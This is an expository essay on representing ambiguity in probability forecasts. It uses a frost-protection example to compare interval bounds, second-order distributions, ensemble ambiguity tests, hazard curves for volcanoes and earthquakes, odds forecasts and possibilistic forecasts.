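According to Manski's "Law of Decreasing Credibility", stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible. The last assumption in the table gives the most precise answer, but if thermometers tend to fail in the cold, that assumption is doubtful. The grower does not need it, because the weaker assumption that at most half the missing nights were frosty leads to the same choice. A grower who knows the thermometer can judge the weaker assumption directly, which is an advantage of publishing the bounds with their assumptions.

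An assumption can also connect ranges from several sources. Manski gives an example with three clinicians, whose records put their patients' chance of survival at 40–70%, 20–60% and 50–100%. If the chance is the same for all three groups, it must lie in all three ranges, so it is between 50% and 60%. The narrowest range, 40–70%, does not affect the result. If the three ranges had no value in common, the assumption would be false.

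Forecasters can also use the lowest and highest figures from several models as the bounds. Manski and two colleagues argued in 2021 that policymakers should treat each credible climate model's forecast as possibly correct, because several dozen groups run such models and nobody has been able to show which is best. Scientists have no agreed test for excluding a model, so a comparison usually includes the models of the teams that chose to take part. Its bounds would therefore depend partly on who volunteers. A fourth frost model that gave 60% would raise the upper bound to 60%, even if the model were poor. But the range may also be too narrow, because models can share errors.

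Climate scientists usually combine their models into a single projection instead, partly because the average of several models' estimates tends to be more accurate than the individual models are on average. Manski points out that this follows from algebra when accuracy is measured by squared error. For the three frost models, the Brier score of the 20% average is 0.032 better than the models' mean score, whether or not frost comes, so the improvement is not evidence that the models should be weighted equally.

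### What an interval settles

Under the cost-loss rule, an interval is enough to make the decision if it lies wholly on one side of C/L, because every possible average then lies on that side too. Growers whose protection costs less than 5% or more than 45% of the potential loss therefore need only the interval. This is guaranteed when the interval spans all the credible models, but it can fail for a 90% range, as the example with a 2% forecast showed.

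If the interval contains C/L, as it does for the grower with a threshold of 30%, the cost-loss rule gives no answer. The grower needs more information or one of the rules for choosing with several probabilities. If growers' thresholds were spread evenly from 0 to 1, the width of the interval would equal the share of growers left without an answer, here 40%.

Savage's worry about an endless hierarchy applies to bounds too. Williamson asks why someone who is unsure of a probability should be sure of its bounds, and concludes that it is best to stop at a single probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives the practical reply that a model of belief should be only as complex as its use requires. An upper bound of 47% rather than 43% makes no difference to the grower with a threshold of 30%, but it matters to a grower with a threshold of 45%. Forecasters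 should round bounds with such users in mind.

### What the bounds leave out

An interval does not show which values within it are more credible. If the three frost models deserve equal weight, the average probability is 20%, and the grower should leave the crop uncovered. If the 45% model deserves a weight of 80% and the others 10% each, the average is 0.5 + 1 + 36 = 37.5%, and the grower should protect the crop. The interval is 5% to 45% in both cases. Its midpoint, 25%, matches neither average and would lead the grower to leave the crop uncovered in the second case, when it needs protection.

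Defenders of intervals can reply that intervals are meant for forecasters who have no credible weights, so the interval omits nothing. That is a good answer for those forecasters, but a forecaster who thinks the 45% model is probably right should say so. The simplest solution is to publish a best guess along with the bounds. The philosopher Aidan Lyon (2017) developed a model of this kind and reported evidence that it can help combine several people's judgments. If the best guess is the average probability, readers can apply every rule for a single night described earlier except the smooth model.

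An interval's width is also a poor measure of how much evidence there is. If two equally reliable witnesses disagree about which way a coin is biased, the interval for heads may be wide despite plenty of evidence. A narrow interval may rest on little evidence, since someone might settle on 50% for a coin only because nothing favours either side.

Giving each outcome a separate interval also loses information about how the outcomes' probabilities are related. In Walley's football example, a win is judged at least as likely as a draw, so a bet that pays $1 on a win and loses $1 on a draw never loses money on average. But the three intervals alone allow probabilities of 1/3 for a win, 1/2 for a draw and 1/6 for a loss, which would make the bet lose about 17 cents on average. An interval for a single yes-or-no event, such as tonight's frost, loses no such information.

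### Intervals that widen with new evidence

In the earlier example, the ticket buyer would pay not to hear a friend's report, which would have turned a definite 50% into a wide range. Statisticians call this widening dilation, and it can also happen to a frost forecast. Suppose the forecaster with the long record gives a definite 20% and then checks a new sensor, which shows either a red or a green light. One colour appears before 80% of frosts and 20% of mild nights, and the other appears the rest of the time, but the forecaster does not know which colour is which.

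The light is red. If red is the frost colour, the chance of frost by Bayes' rule is:

(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 50%

If red is the other colour, the chance is:

(0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8) = 6%

The forecast therefore widens from 20% to a range of 6% to 50%. A green light would have had the same effect. The grower with a threshold of 30% had a clear choice before the reading but not after it.

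The philosopher Roger White argued in 2010, using a similar puzzle about a coin, that this widening is a sign of bad reasoning. If you know your interval will be 6% to 50% whatever you see, it seems you should hold that interval already. One reply is to imagine two forecasters, one convinced that red means frost and the other that green does. Both say 20% before the reading, and afterwards one says 50% and the other 6%. Neither has reasoned badly. They disagreed about the light from the start, and the reading only revealed it. The same is true of one person torn between the two views.

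A second reply is that the two readings lead to different beliefs, even though they lead to the same interval. After a red light, the 50% figure applies if red is the frost colour, and after a green light, it applies if red is not. If the manual turns up, the forecaster will know which end of the interval to choose. The problem of dilation therefore comes partly from reporting only the bounds, since the set of probabilities behind them retains this information.

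Other researchers blame the updating rule. Gong and Meng (2017), in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, argue that choosing a rule for updating a set of probabilities amounts to assuming something about why information is missing. *Constriction for sets of probabilities* (2023) explores rules under which an interval can narrow instead of widening. Eva and Stern, in *Comparative Opinion Loss*, show that a much broader class of theories also allows rational people to become less opinionated as they gather evidence, so the effect is not limited to probability intervals.

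These replies show that dilation need not be irrational, but the grower is still worse off. Someone who thinks the two colour schemes are equally likely gets an average of 20% after either light, and so can ignore the sensor. A forecaster who publishes only the new interval withholds a useful forecast because of a reading that nobody can interpret. It would be better to publish the 20% and leave the sensor out until someone finds out which colour scheme it uses.

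### Intervals too wide to use

Cautious forecasters can end up with bounds so wide that they support almost no conclusions. The statistician William Cochran helped propose a cautious treatment of missing survey answers in 1954 but later thought the resulting errors were too large to be useful. Manski argues that researchers with wide bounds should accept that they cannot draw the strong conclusions they wanted. Users can then see which further assumption they would need to believe in order to act.

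An interval that starts at 0% to 100% has a more serious problem, because even strong evidence can leave it unchanged. Suppose the forecaster has no idea whether a new field lies in a frost hollow, where cold air collects, and gives this a chance of 0% to 100%. Evidence then arrives that is 1,000 times as likely if the field is in a hollow. A starting probability of 0% stays at 0%, one of 100% stays at 100%, and every value in between remains possible, so the interval does not change. With a starting interval of 1% to 99%, the same evidence raises the lower bound to 91%. Walley accepted that vacuous starting intervals, such as 0% to 100%, are of little practical use and recommended nearly vacuous ones, which evidence can narrow.

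A forecaster might also widen an interval simply to avoid being wrong. In the betting game, Forecaster can announce 0% to 100% every night and never lose money. Over 100 independent nights, 40 frosts would be strong evidence against a forecaster who always said 20%, but not against one who always said 5% to 45%.

De Cooman and De Bock extend the idea of calibration to intervals by requiring that, over a long run of forecasts, the share of frosts lie between the average lower bound and the average upper bound. A forecaster who gives narrow intervals takes a greater risk of error but settles the decision for more users. Users can therefore ask for two records, one of how often the intervals were narrow enough to decide on and one of whether the share of frosts fell within the average bounds. Whether a single score can combine the two fairly is a separate problem.

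They also prove that a wide interval does not always reflect a lack of effort. In their theory, a sequence of outcomes counts as random for a forecast if no permitted strategy for betting on it could make Sceptic infinitely rich without borrowing. They construct sequences that are random for a fixed interval but not for any more precise forecast that a computer could calculate, even one that changes from night to night. The proof concerns infinite sequences, though, and does not show that frost behaves like one of them, so a forecaster who says "between 5% and 45%" still has to explain why the bounds could not be closer together.

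## Second-order distributions

An interval of 5% to 45% doesn't tell the grower how likely each value within it is. A second-order distribution assigns a weight to each possible probability. The three frost models' forecasts of 5%, 10% and 45%, weighted one third each, form a small second-order distribution. *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) extends the definition to forecasts with more than two possible outcomes.

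Machine learning researchers usually build second-order forecasts from several trained predictors, according to *Uncertainty Quantification in Pairwise Difference Learning for Classification* (2026). *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025) does this for El Niño, using the disagreement among neural networks to measure doubt about their probabilities.

### Two records with nearly the same average

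A forecaster who counts past events instead of comparing models usually gets a smooth curve over possible probabilities. The standard choice is the Beta distribution, which has two parameters, a and b. *Research Note on Uncertain Probabilities and Abstract Argumentation* (2022) treats a as the amount of evidence for the event and b as the amount against it. The mean is m = a/(a + b), and the variance is m(1 − m)/(a + b + 1), so the curve narrows as evidence accumulates.

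A forecaster who considers every probability of frost from 0 to 1 equally likely starts with a Beta(a, b) distribution in which a and b are both 1. Each frosty night adds 1 to a, and each mild night adds 1 to b.

| | 2 frosts in 10 nights | 20 frosts in 100 nights |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution | Beta(3, 9) | Beta(21, 81) |
| Average probability | 25% | 20.6% |
| Standard deviation | 12 points | 4 points |
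| 90% range | 8–47% | 14–27% |
| Weight on probabilities above 30% | 31% | 1.4% |
| Chance of frost on both of the next two nights | 7.7% | 4.4% |
| Average after one more frost | 30.8% | 21.4% |

Both averages are below 30%, so the grower with that threshold leaves the crop uncovered tonight in either case. One more frost would change that decision under the ten-night record but would hardly matter under the hundred-night record. If a forecaster publishes only a and b, users can calculate everything in the table.

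If the same unknown chance of frost applies on both nights, the chance of two frosts is the square of the average chance plus the variance. For the three frost models, that is 0.04 + 0.032, or 7.2%, as calculated earlier. A grower who could survive one frost but not two therefore needs only the average and the variance to calculate the risk of two.

### Weights the forecaster may not have

The forecaster has to choose a starting curve before counting any nights. Starting from the equivalent of one frost and one mild night, as above, the ten-night record gives an average of 25%. Starting from half a frost and half a mild night gives 22.7%, and starting from nothing gives 20%. A grower with a threshold of 24% would protect the crop only under the first choice. After 20 frosts in 100 nights, the three starting points give 20.6%, 20.3% and 20%, so the choice hardly matters. The forecaster's judgment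 therefore affects the result most when there is little data, which is also when users have most reason to ask about ambiguity.

Weights on models are harder to defend, because there may be no count to base them on. A forecaster who invents them gives users a curve that looks precise but is more misleading than an interval. As a compromise, the forecaster can publish a range of weights, which may be enough to settle a decision. For the grower, it was enough to know that the 45% model deserved a weight of less than 60%.

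### Whether the weights need weights

Savage's endless hierarchy is not a problem for a forecast about a single series of nights, which needs only two levels.

Suppose the forecaster cannot decide between two sets of weights. One gives each frost model a third. The other gives 45% to each of the two low models and 10% to the 45% model. If both sets seem equally credible, the forecaster can average them, which gives the two low models 39.2% each and the 45% model 21.7%. This single set of weights makes exactly the same predictions as the doubt about two sets:

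| | Frost tonight | Frost on both nights |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 20% | 7.2% |
| Low weight on the 45% model | 11.3% | 2.6% |
| Average of the two rows | 15.6% | 4.9% |
| Averaged weights | 15.6% | 4.9% |

The forecasts match because the chance of any sequence of frosts is a sum in which each model's weight multiplies a number that does not depend on the weights. Averaging the weights therefore gives the same answer as averaging the results, so a third level adds nothing to the forecast, even for a user who learns from each night.

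A third level can be useful when the forecast covers several series. If each of a grower's fields has its own chance of frost, the second level can describe how that chance varies between fields. The grower may also be unsure how much it varies, and a third level can describe that uncertainty, which records from more fields would help reduce. So the number of levels depends on how many kinds of things there are to learn.

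Averaging models cannot help if the right one is missing, which is Judd's third level of uncertainty. No weights on 5%, 10% and 45% will produce a forecast of 70%. The forecaster can discover this error only by checking the forecasts against outcomes or finding a better model.

### What is uncertain in an ensemble's probability

Weather services cannot simply count frosts on nights like tonight, because the atmosphere never repeats itself exactly, so they rely on ensembles. Allen defines the probability that an ensemble is meant to estimate using an imaginary, endless record in which neither the forecasting model nor the climate changes. The definition considers every occasion in that record when the model produced exactly today's forecast. The weather that followed would vary, because the model's estimate of the starting conditions always contains errors. The true probability of frost for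 this model is the share of those occasions on which frost followed.

A real ensemble misses this figure partly because it has too few members, as Allen's comparison of 30 and 80 members showed. In *Huge Ensembles Part II* (2024), 1,340 of 7,424 members, or 18%, passed the threshold for extreme weather in Shreveport, Louisiana. A 58-member ensemble gave 17%, but its sampling uncertainty was about ten times as large.

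Adding members to an ensemble does not fix every error, and the errors that remain vary from day to day. Allen gives the example of an ensemble whose members all use the same approximation for convection, the rising of warm air that causes thunderstorms. The flaw in that approximation does no harm on days without convection, but on other days the probabilities may be well off, and the forecaster cannot know in advance by how much.

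Ambiguity does not always increase with uncertainty about the weather. For example, a carefully designed ensemble built on a poor model would produce wide forecasts with little ambiguity. Forecasts could also be narrow but highly ambiguous if they came from a badly designed ensemble built on an excellent model.

### Three ways to estimate the distribution

Allen tested three methods on an artificial atmosphere devised by the meteorologist Edward Lorenz, which has 8 large, slow variables and 256 small, fast ones. The full equations simulated the real weather. The forecasting model tracked only the 8 large variables and replaced the small ones with an approximate formula plus random noise, much as real weather models approximate clouds. Each ensemble had 21 members.

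Allen built an ensemble of ensembles by running 100 ensembles for the same situation, each with its own variations in the starting conditions and its own random model settings. Each ensemble gave a probability, and the 100 probabilities formed the second-order distribution. No weather service would do this, since the same computing power could run one much better ensemble. Allen used it as the benchmark for two methods that need less computing power.

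**Sampling from past errors.** This is the method behind the earlier example of a 55% forecast. It uses the record of how far an ensemble has missed before:

1. Correct the ensemble's average errors by shifting its members and stretching or squeezing their spread.
2. Collect the errors that remain, from one forecast to the next, in the ensemble's mean and in its spread.
3. Draw one error of each kind at random.
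4. Work out how far the ensemble's mean must be from freezing for it to give the stated probability.
5. Undo the drawn errors and recalculate the chance of frost.
6. Repeat the last three steps 50,000 times.

For example, suppose the forecast chance of frost is 20% and the members' temperatures follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 degrees. The curve's centre is then 1.7 degrees above freezing. Suppose the errors drawn are that the ensemble is 1 degree too warm and has only 90% of the spread it should have. The corrected curve is centred 0.7 degrees above freezing, with a standard deviation of 2.2 degrees, and the chance of frost is 38%. If the members' standard deviation were 6 degrees, correcting the same errors would raise the chance from 20% to only 27%.

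A narrow ensemble is therefore more sensitive to errors than a wide one. Allen found this in data from the US weather service's global ensemble. For a forecast of 15%, the true probability could be anywhere from 0% to above 55% when the members' standard deviation was 2 degrees, and from 0% to 40% when it was 8 degrees.

**Resampling the members.** This method draws 21 members at random, allowing repeats, and does so 10,000 times, using the same technique that gave the ranges for 30 and 80 members. Resampling alone cannot show errors that all members share, so Allen also shifted and stretched each new set by random amounts based on past errors. Past errors already include the effect of having few members, so Allen first removed that effect to avoid counting it twice. The method adapts to each day's ensemble, but a weather service would have to repeat the 10,000 draws for every place and variable.

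Both of the less computationally demanding methods compared poorly with the benchmark at the shortest lead times, where their 90% ranges could be almost 30 percentage points too narrow. At lead times when forecast errors were growing fastest, sampling from past errors usually came within 10 points of the benchmark and resampling within 5. Allen considered the poor results at short lead times tolerable because most probabilities there are close to 0% or 100%.

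In the benchmark, ambiguity shrank as lead time increased. Allen chose events with an average probability of 50% and tracked one case in detail. Its 90% range was 7–92% at the shortest lead time but only 33–67% near the end of the test, because the ensembles had spread out and small shifts no longer changed the probability much. Allen points out that the benchmark is also flawed, because a hundred ensembles are still only a sample and any weakness they share makes the range too narrow.

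In *Estimation of Ambiguity in Ensemble Forecasts*, Eckel, Allen and Sittel (2012) applied the two methods that need less computation to five-day temperature forecasts from Japan's weather agency. Ambiguity fell when they used a better calibration method than correcting average errors alone. They concluded that both methods of estimating ambiguity had deficiencies but enough skill to be candidates for use in decisions, a topic they left to a companion paper.

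### What the estimates were worth to users

Allen first tested the estimates by averaging each distribution into a single probability and having users with every cost-loss ratio act on it. The test covered 800 forecasts of a common event and 800 of a rare one at each lead time. Compared with one ordinary ensemble, the ensemble of ensembles significantly improved the value of the common-event forecasts at all but the shorter lead times. For the rare event, the gains were significant only at scattered lead times. The two methods that needed less computation gave no significant gain for either event.

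The methods that need less computation fail here because they centre their distribution on the ensemble's own probability, so averaging the distribution (folding) gives back nearly the same number. In one case, the ensemble gave 40%, while the average across all 100 ensembles was about 20%. Resampling estimated the width of the distribution fairly well, at 34 points against the benchmark's 27, but centred it too high. Folding gave 36.4% with resampling and 19.5% with the benchmark, so a user with a threshold of 30% would have made opposite decisions depending on the method.

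Allen also pooled the 100 ensembles into one with 2,100 members. The pooled ensemble did at least as well as the ensemble of ensembles, so a weather service with more computing power should use it to run a larger ensemble. The result also fits the argument that the average probability is enough for an ordinary user. The ensemble of ensembles helped because it produced a better average, and users did not use the spread.

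The other test, on repeat false alarms, did use the spread. It covered five-day forecasts of freezing temperatures from the US global ensemble at 1,620 points across the country. Allen set the rules using two months of one winter and tested them on 50,220 pairs of forecasts and outcomes from January 2009. After a false alarm, a user could cancel the next protective action at the same place.

One way to decide when to cancel uses the overlap, the share of the second-order distribution on the other side of the user's threshold. If the forecast is 35%, the threshold is 30% and a quarter of the distribution lies below 30%, the overlap is 25%. The user cancels if the overlap exceeds a cutoff. Allen compared a cutoff chosen from a rough guess about users' needs with one tuned on the earlier winter, and both with rules that ignore ambiguity:

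| Rule after a false alarm | Repeat false alarms | Cost to the user's main results |
|---|---|---|
| Always cancel | None | Significant at cost-loss ratios up to 90% |
| Toss a coin | About 60% fewer | Significant up to 80% |
| Lower the forecast by 5 points | 11–32% fewer at ratios of 1–9%, little change for most others | Not significant |
| Cancel if the overlap exceeds the guessed cutoff | Significantly fewer | Significant up to 12% |
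| Cancel if the overlap exceeds the tuned cutoff | Significantly fewer | Not significant |

Cancelling is dangerous for users with a low cost-loss ratio. For a user whose loss is 100 times the cost of protection, always cancelling would have raised the number of missed freezes from 35 to 1,767. That user's tuned cutoff was 31.5%, so they cancelled only when at least that much of the distribution was on the other side of their threshold.

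The tuned rule did best, but the comparison was biased in its favour. Allen chose its cutoff separately for each cost-loss ratio, while the simpler rule lowered the forecast by 5 points for every user. Allen did not test a reduction tuned in the same way, which would have been a fairer comparison. The tuned cutoff was also the lowest that caused no significant loss in the earlier winter, so a small loss may remain. The test covered one month and treated neighbouring points as independent, although a cold spell affects many of them at once, so the reduction in false alarms is less certain than it looks. It is therefore still unclear how much of the benefit requires the distribution and how much a simpler adjustment to the probability could provide.

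### Volcanoes and earthquakes

Hazard scientists have better reason than weather forecasters to publish whole distributions, because their records are so short. Lava domes, mounds of thick lava that build up over a volcano's vent, can grow for months or for decades. *The Longevity of Lava Dome Eruptions* (2015) forecasts how long eruptions already under way will continue, and gives a curve of possible probabilities:

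| Volcano | Average chance of lasting ten more years | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Sinabung, Indonesia | 33.7% | 17.8–49.8% |
| Soufrière Hills, Montserrat | 75.5% | 64.8–84.2% |

The range for Soufrière Hills is narrower mainly because its eruption had already lasted longer. A forecast that used only the best-fitting values of the model's parameters would come close to the average but would not show how the ranges differ. If officials would move a town permanently when the chance of ten more years of eruption exceeded 45%, the whole range for Soufrière Hills would be above their threshold. At Sinabung, the average is below the threshold but part of the range is above it, so officials who can postpone the decision have a reason to gather more evidence.

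Earthquake forecasters have an even harder problem. *Earthquake hazard and risk analysis for natural and induced seismicity* notes that earthquakes come from processes lasting millennia, while detailed observations cover only decades. Even where recordings of strong shaking are plentiful, researchers derive models from them that give different predictions, so forecasters run many combinations of models. But *The epistemic and aleatory uncertainties of the ETAS-type models*, a study of earthquakes in central Italy, warns that any such collection understates how much scientists do not know, because it leaves out models nobody has built.

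The seismologist Warner Marzocchi and colleagues published a partial remedy in 2015. *Comprehensive Probabilistic Tsunami Hazard Assessment in the Makran Subduction Zone* (2020) applies it to tsunamis from the undersea fault zone off Iran and Pakistan. Each combination of models gives a probability that the waves will exceed some height. The method treats these probabilities as a sample from a wider distribution instead of a complete list, and fits a Beta distribution with the same mean and variance.

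For the three frost models, with an average of 20% and a variance of 0.032, the result is about Beta(0.81, 3.24). This distribution puts 11% of its weight on probabilities above 45%, the highest probability from any of the models. The average is still 20% and the chance of two frosts is still 7.2%, because both depend only on the average and the variance. The change matters more to a user who chooses by the worst case. A Beta distribution extends to 100%, so this user would have to pick a cutoff, such as the value with 5% of the weight above it.

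A second-order distribution can still be wrong, and Marzocchi and Jordan (2014) describe a way to test it in *Testing for Ontological Errors in Probabilistic Forecasting Models of Natural Systems*. They define an ontological error as one that lies outside all the uncertainty the forecaster has allowed for. To test for one, scientists must first decide, independently of the model, which events count as alike. Those events have a definite frequency, which scientists can compare with the whole second-order distribution.

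Suppose frost came on 70 of 100 nights that everyone agreed were like tonight. If one of the three models were right, the chance of at least 70 frosts would be less than one in a million, so the forecaster would have to conclude that the right model was missing. Under the Beta curve, the chance is between 1% and 2%, which is a strong reason to doubt the curve but doesn't prove it wrong. A frost forecaster can collect 100 similar nights in a few winters, but collecting that many cases of the largest earthquakes on one fault would take thousands of years. The weights in the upper part of the earthquake curve, which matter most for safety, therefore depend largely on the judgment of the scientists who chose the models.

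## Forecasts that leave part of the belief unassigned

No weighting of the three frost models accounts for the chance that all three are wrong. Three other formats let the forecaster leave some belief unassigned. In an odds forecast, the forecaster gives odds for each outcome, and the probabilities implied by those odds may add up to more than one. In a possibilistic forecast, the forecaster rates how plausible each outcome is and need not rate any of them as fully plausible. The third format is an ordinary probability forecast with a stated chance that the model behind it will fail.

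### How large the excess should be

Judd, who proposed charging prices that add up to more than one, also worked out how far above one the total should be. The buyer of the $1 tickets knows the true probabilities and has to bet every time. The forecaster wants prices as close to probabilities as possible, and so looks for the lowest total at which the buyer's expected gain, averaged over the true probabilities the forecaster thinks possible, is zero.

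The answer depends on how the bettor bets. The simplest formula is for a bettor with logarithmic utility, who follows Kelly's strategy of staking everything each time. The price of outcome i is then

qᵢ = π̄ᵢ × e^α, where α = (average of Σπᵢ ln πᵢ) − Σπ̄ᵢ ln π̄ᵢ.

Here π̄ᵢ is the average probability of outcome i. The sum Σπᵢ ln πᵢ measures how predictable the outcome is to someone who knows the true probabilities, and the forecaster averages it over all the probabilities that might be true. The second sum measures the same thing for someone who knows only the average probabilities. The difference, α, is the bettor's advantage, and e^α is the mark-up that cancels it.

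Suppose an event has happened once in 10 trials, and the forecaster started by thinking every probability equally likely. The average probability is 2/12, or 16.7%. For counts like these, the first term of α uses the harmonic numbers Hₖ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k:

(2/12)(H₂ − H₁₂) + (10/12)(H₁₀ − H₁₂) = −0.412

The second term is (2/12) ln(2/12) + (10/12) ln(10/12) = −0.451, so α is 0.038 and the mark-up is 1.039. The prices are 0.173 for the event and 0.866 against it, which add up to 1.039. With 10 events in 100 trials, the prices add up to about 1.005, and with 100 in 1,000, about 1.0005. Most of the gap between the price of 0.173 and the observed 10% comes from the starting assumption, which raised the average to 16.7%, and the mark-up adds less than a percentage point.

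For the three frost models with equal weights, the mark-up is 1.10. A frost ticket costs 22 cents and a ticket on a mild night costs 88 cents. The table shows how an all-knowing bettor's money typically changes each night:

| True chance of frost | Prices of 20 and 80 cents | Prices of 22 and 88 cents |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | +9.8% | −0.3% |
| 10% | +3.7% | −5.8% |
| 45% | +17.2% | +6.4% |

At the higher prices, the three changes cancel out when multiplied together. The forecaster still loses heavily if the 45% model is right, but no longer loses under every model.

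Dividing each price by the sum of the prices recovers the average probabilities, 20% and 80%. With this kind of bettor, an odds forecast consists of the average probability and one number for the doubt about it. The forecaster needs weights on the models to calculate either number, so the method does not help someone who cannot justify any weights.

Judd also considers a bettor who stakes a fixed small amount each time, all on the best-value ticket. The same three models then give prices of about 45 cents for frost and 92 cents for a mild night, a total of 1.37. With fixed stakes, the excess over 1 shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/√n instead of 1/n, where n is the number of trials. A grower reading the forecast would see either 22 or 45 cents for frost, depending on which kind of bettor the forecaster assumed. This is a serious weakness in a public forecast, because a grower with a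 30% threshold would decide differently at the two prices.

Leonard Smith, a physicist who worked with Frigg on the fish-pond example, makes a similar argument about insurance in *Pragmatic Bayes* (2015). An insurer who wants only to break even, and whose model is imperfect, must charge prices that add up to more than one. In *Integrating Information, Misinformation and Desire*, a chapter on energy trading, Smith (2015) calls such prices sustainable odds. They would let a cooperative market use weather forecasts to offer better terms than those based on historical averages without going bankrupt. The chapter gives no rule for how far to raise the prices, but Judd does.

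### Using the price directly

When the grower insures with frost tickets, the certain loss is the ticket price times the potential loss. At 22 cents per dollar, that is 22, still less than the 30 that protection costs.

The grower does not need to convert the price into a probability, and doing so would be a mistake. Rescaling turns 22 cents into 20%, but a grower who sets aside 20 to insure a loss of 100 will get cover for only about 91.

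Judd also allows for protection that only reduces the damage. Suppose frost would still do 10 of damage to a protected crop. Protection costs 30 and insuring the remaining damage costs 2.2, for a certain loss of 32.2, compared with 22 for insurance alone. The grower should protect only if the frost price is above C/(L + C − M), where C is the cost of protection, L is the loss without it and M is the total cost, including protection, if frost hits a protected crop. Here the threshold is 30/(100 + 30 − 40), or 33 cents.

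A user who gains from frost needs the ticket that pays on a mild night. The winery pays 15 for pickers and earns 100 if frost comes. To guarantee that income, it would have to spend 88 on tickets that pay 100 on a mild night, which leaves 100 − 15 − 88 = −3 whatever happens. A winery that insists on certainty should therefore not hire the pickers.

Together, the two prices work like an interval of 12% to 22% for the chance of frost, and the excess is its width. None of the three models gives a figure in that range. Users can therefore learn from the prices the terms on which the forecaster would break even, but not the worst credible case.

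This assumes that the forecaster actually sells the tickets. If not, the grower can only compare the price with C/L, as they would a probability. Growers whose protection costs between 20 and 22 would then pay more than 20 to avoid an average loss of 20. They would be treating a margin meant to protect the forecaster as extra risk to the crop.

### The Heathrow test

Judd tested odds forecasts on London Heathrow temperatures over 183 days in the first half of 2005, using a US ensemble and lead times of one to ten days. The event was a minimum temperature more than 3 degrees below the model's temperature at the time the forecast was issued. One method counted the ensemble members that passed the threshold and set prices as in the counting example. Another fitted a bell curve to the members and allowed for uncertainty about its centre and spread. A third, included for comparison, used the bell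 curve's plain probability but never charged less than 10 cents. Without that minimum price, the bettor's winnings on rare events were "astronomical".

The bettor's own probabilities came from a narrow bell curve, with a standard deviation of 1.1 degrees, centred on the calibrated model temperature. Judd describes this as hardly a forecast at all, since it was meant to stand in for an opponent who knows almost everything. The table shows the bettor's total winnings for some of the lead times, with a stake of one unit a day and a target of zero winnings.

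| Lead time (days) | Odds from counting members | Odds from a bell curve | Capped probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.3 | 47.6 | 36.2 |
| 2 | 65.5 | −11.7 | 160 |
| 3 | 117 | 14.9 | 233 |
| 5 | 70.9 | 68.2 | 186 |
| 7 | 80.5 | 82.6 | 196 |
| 10 | 147 | 130 | 325 |

Across all ten lead times, the bettor won an average of about 200 units from the capped probabilities, 87 from the counting odds and 42 from the bell-curve odds. The bell-curve results are erratic, and much of the variation comes from a few bets. Adding a 10-cent minimum to the odds methods would have changed only about ten bets but reduced the large losses at five, seven and ten days to the level of the neighbouring lead times.

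Judd concedes that it would be optimistic to say the odds methods met their target at lead times of five days or more. A bettor who staked everything each day against the bell-curve odds, with prices set for that kind of betting, would have lost money on forecasts one and two days ahead. On forecasts five days ahead, the same bettor would have multiplied the starting money by about 35,000 in half a year.

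The calculation assumes that the forecaster has the right kind of model and is unsure only of its settings. In one forecast, the whole ensemble missed the temperatures that followed at lead times of six to seven and a half days. Allowing for reasonable doubt about a bell curve's centre and spread does not correct for an ensemble that is in the wrong place, so the prices were still too low. Judd expects better statistical models to do better. The odds did better than a crude minimum price at one airport, but Judd did not compare them with well-calibrated probabilities, so the test does not show that a forecaster who first corrected the probabilities would still need the odds.

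### Possibility and necessity

In possibility theory, which Lotfi Zadeh introduced in 1978, the forecaster rates how compatible each outcome is with the evidence, from 0 to 1. The possibility of an event that covers several outcomes is the highest of their ratings, whereas probabilities would be added. The necessity of an event is 1 minus the possibility of its opposite, so it is higher when the alternatives are less plausible.

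The standard theory requires at least one outcome to have a possibility of 1. The probability of an event then lies somewhere between its necessity and its possibility. The first frost forecaster could give a mild night a possibility of 1 and frost 0.45. The necessity of frost is 1 minus the possibility of a mild night, which is 0, so the chance of frost is between 0% and 45%. The lower bound of 5% is lost because, in the standard theory, any event with a possibility below 1 has a necessity of 0. This doesn't matter to the grower who protects against the worst case, but it does matter to the winery.

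Lawson drops the requirement that some outcome must be fully possible. If the highest possibility is below 1, the shortfall is the forecaster's ignorance. The running example uses the risk categories of the US Storm Prediction Center, which run from none through marginal, slight, enhanced and moderate to high. On a day with all the ingredients for severe storms, a forecaster might give these numbers:

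| Category | Possibility | Probability after conversion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 3% |
| Marginal | 0 | 0% |
| Slight | 0.10 | 6% |
| Enhanced | 0.20 | 12% |
| Moderate | 0.75 | 45% |
| High | 0.15 | 9% |
| Unsure | | 25% |

Moderate has the highest possibility, 0.75, so the ignorance is 0.25. To turn the possibilities into probabilities, Lawson sets aside the 0.25 as an "unsure" outcome and divides the other 0.75 among the categories in proportion to their possibilities. Rescaling the possibilities to add up to one would instead give moderate 60%, even if the forecaster had halved every number to show greater doubt.

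When no outcome is fully possible, the usual bounds can contradict each other. The largest possibility among the other categories is 0.20, so the necessity of moderate is 0.80, which exceeds its possibility of 0.75. Lawson avoids this by first dividing every possibility by the largest one, which gives moderate a conditional necessity of 1 − 0.20/0.75 = 0.73. This measures how far moderate is ahead of the next most possible category, assuming that the forecaster's picture of the day is broadly right. However, it is no longer a lower bound on a probability, which was the main benefit of necessity for a decision maker.

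According to Lawson, 0.75 does not mean that moderate days will follow 75% of such forecasts. The number can come from expert rules that turn weather measurements into grades, as in forecasts of air quality in Utah, from the spread of an ensemble, or from a forecaster's own judgement. What counts as 0.75 can differ between these sources, and a user with a cost-loss ratio of 0.5 cannot tell from that number whether to act. The converted probabilities can be compared with the ratio, but the conversion requires deciding how to divide up the doubt.

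### Five numbers for judging a possibilistic forecast

After the outcome is known, Lawson rates the forecast with five numbers. Depth-of-truth is the possibility the forecaster gave to what happened, divided by the peak. Diffuseness is the average of all the possibilities after the same division, so a forecast concentrated on one category has a low value. The support margin is depth-of-truth minus diffuseness, and is positive if the outcome received more support than the average category. Ignorance is unchanged from the forecast. The last is the conditional necessity of the category that occurred, which is above zero only if that category had a higher possibility than every other.

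The table applies these to the storm forecast for two possible outcomes. The last column is one of Lawson's examples, in which the forecaster gave 0.85 to "none" and no possibility to "moderate", which then occurred.

| | Storm forecast, moderate occurs | Storm forecast, high occurs | Confident miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth-of-truth | 1 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Diffuseness | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Support margin | +0.72 | −0.08 | −0.20 |
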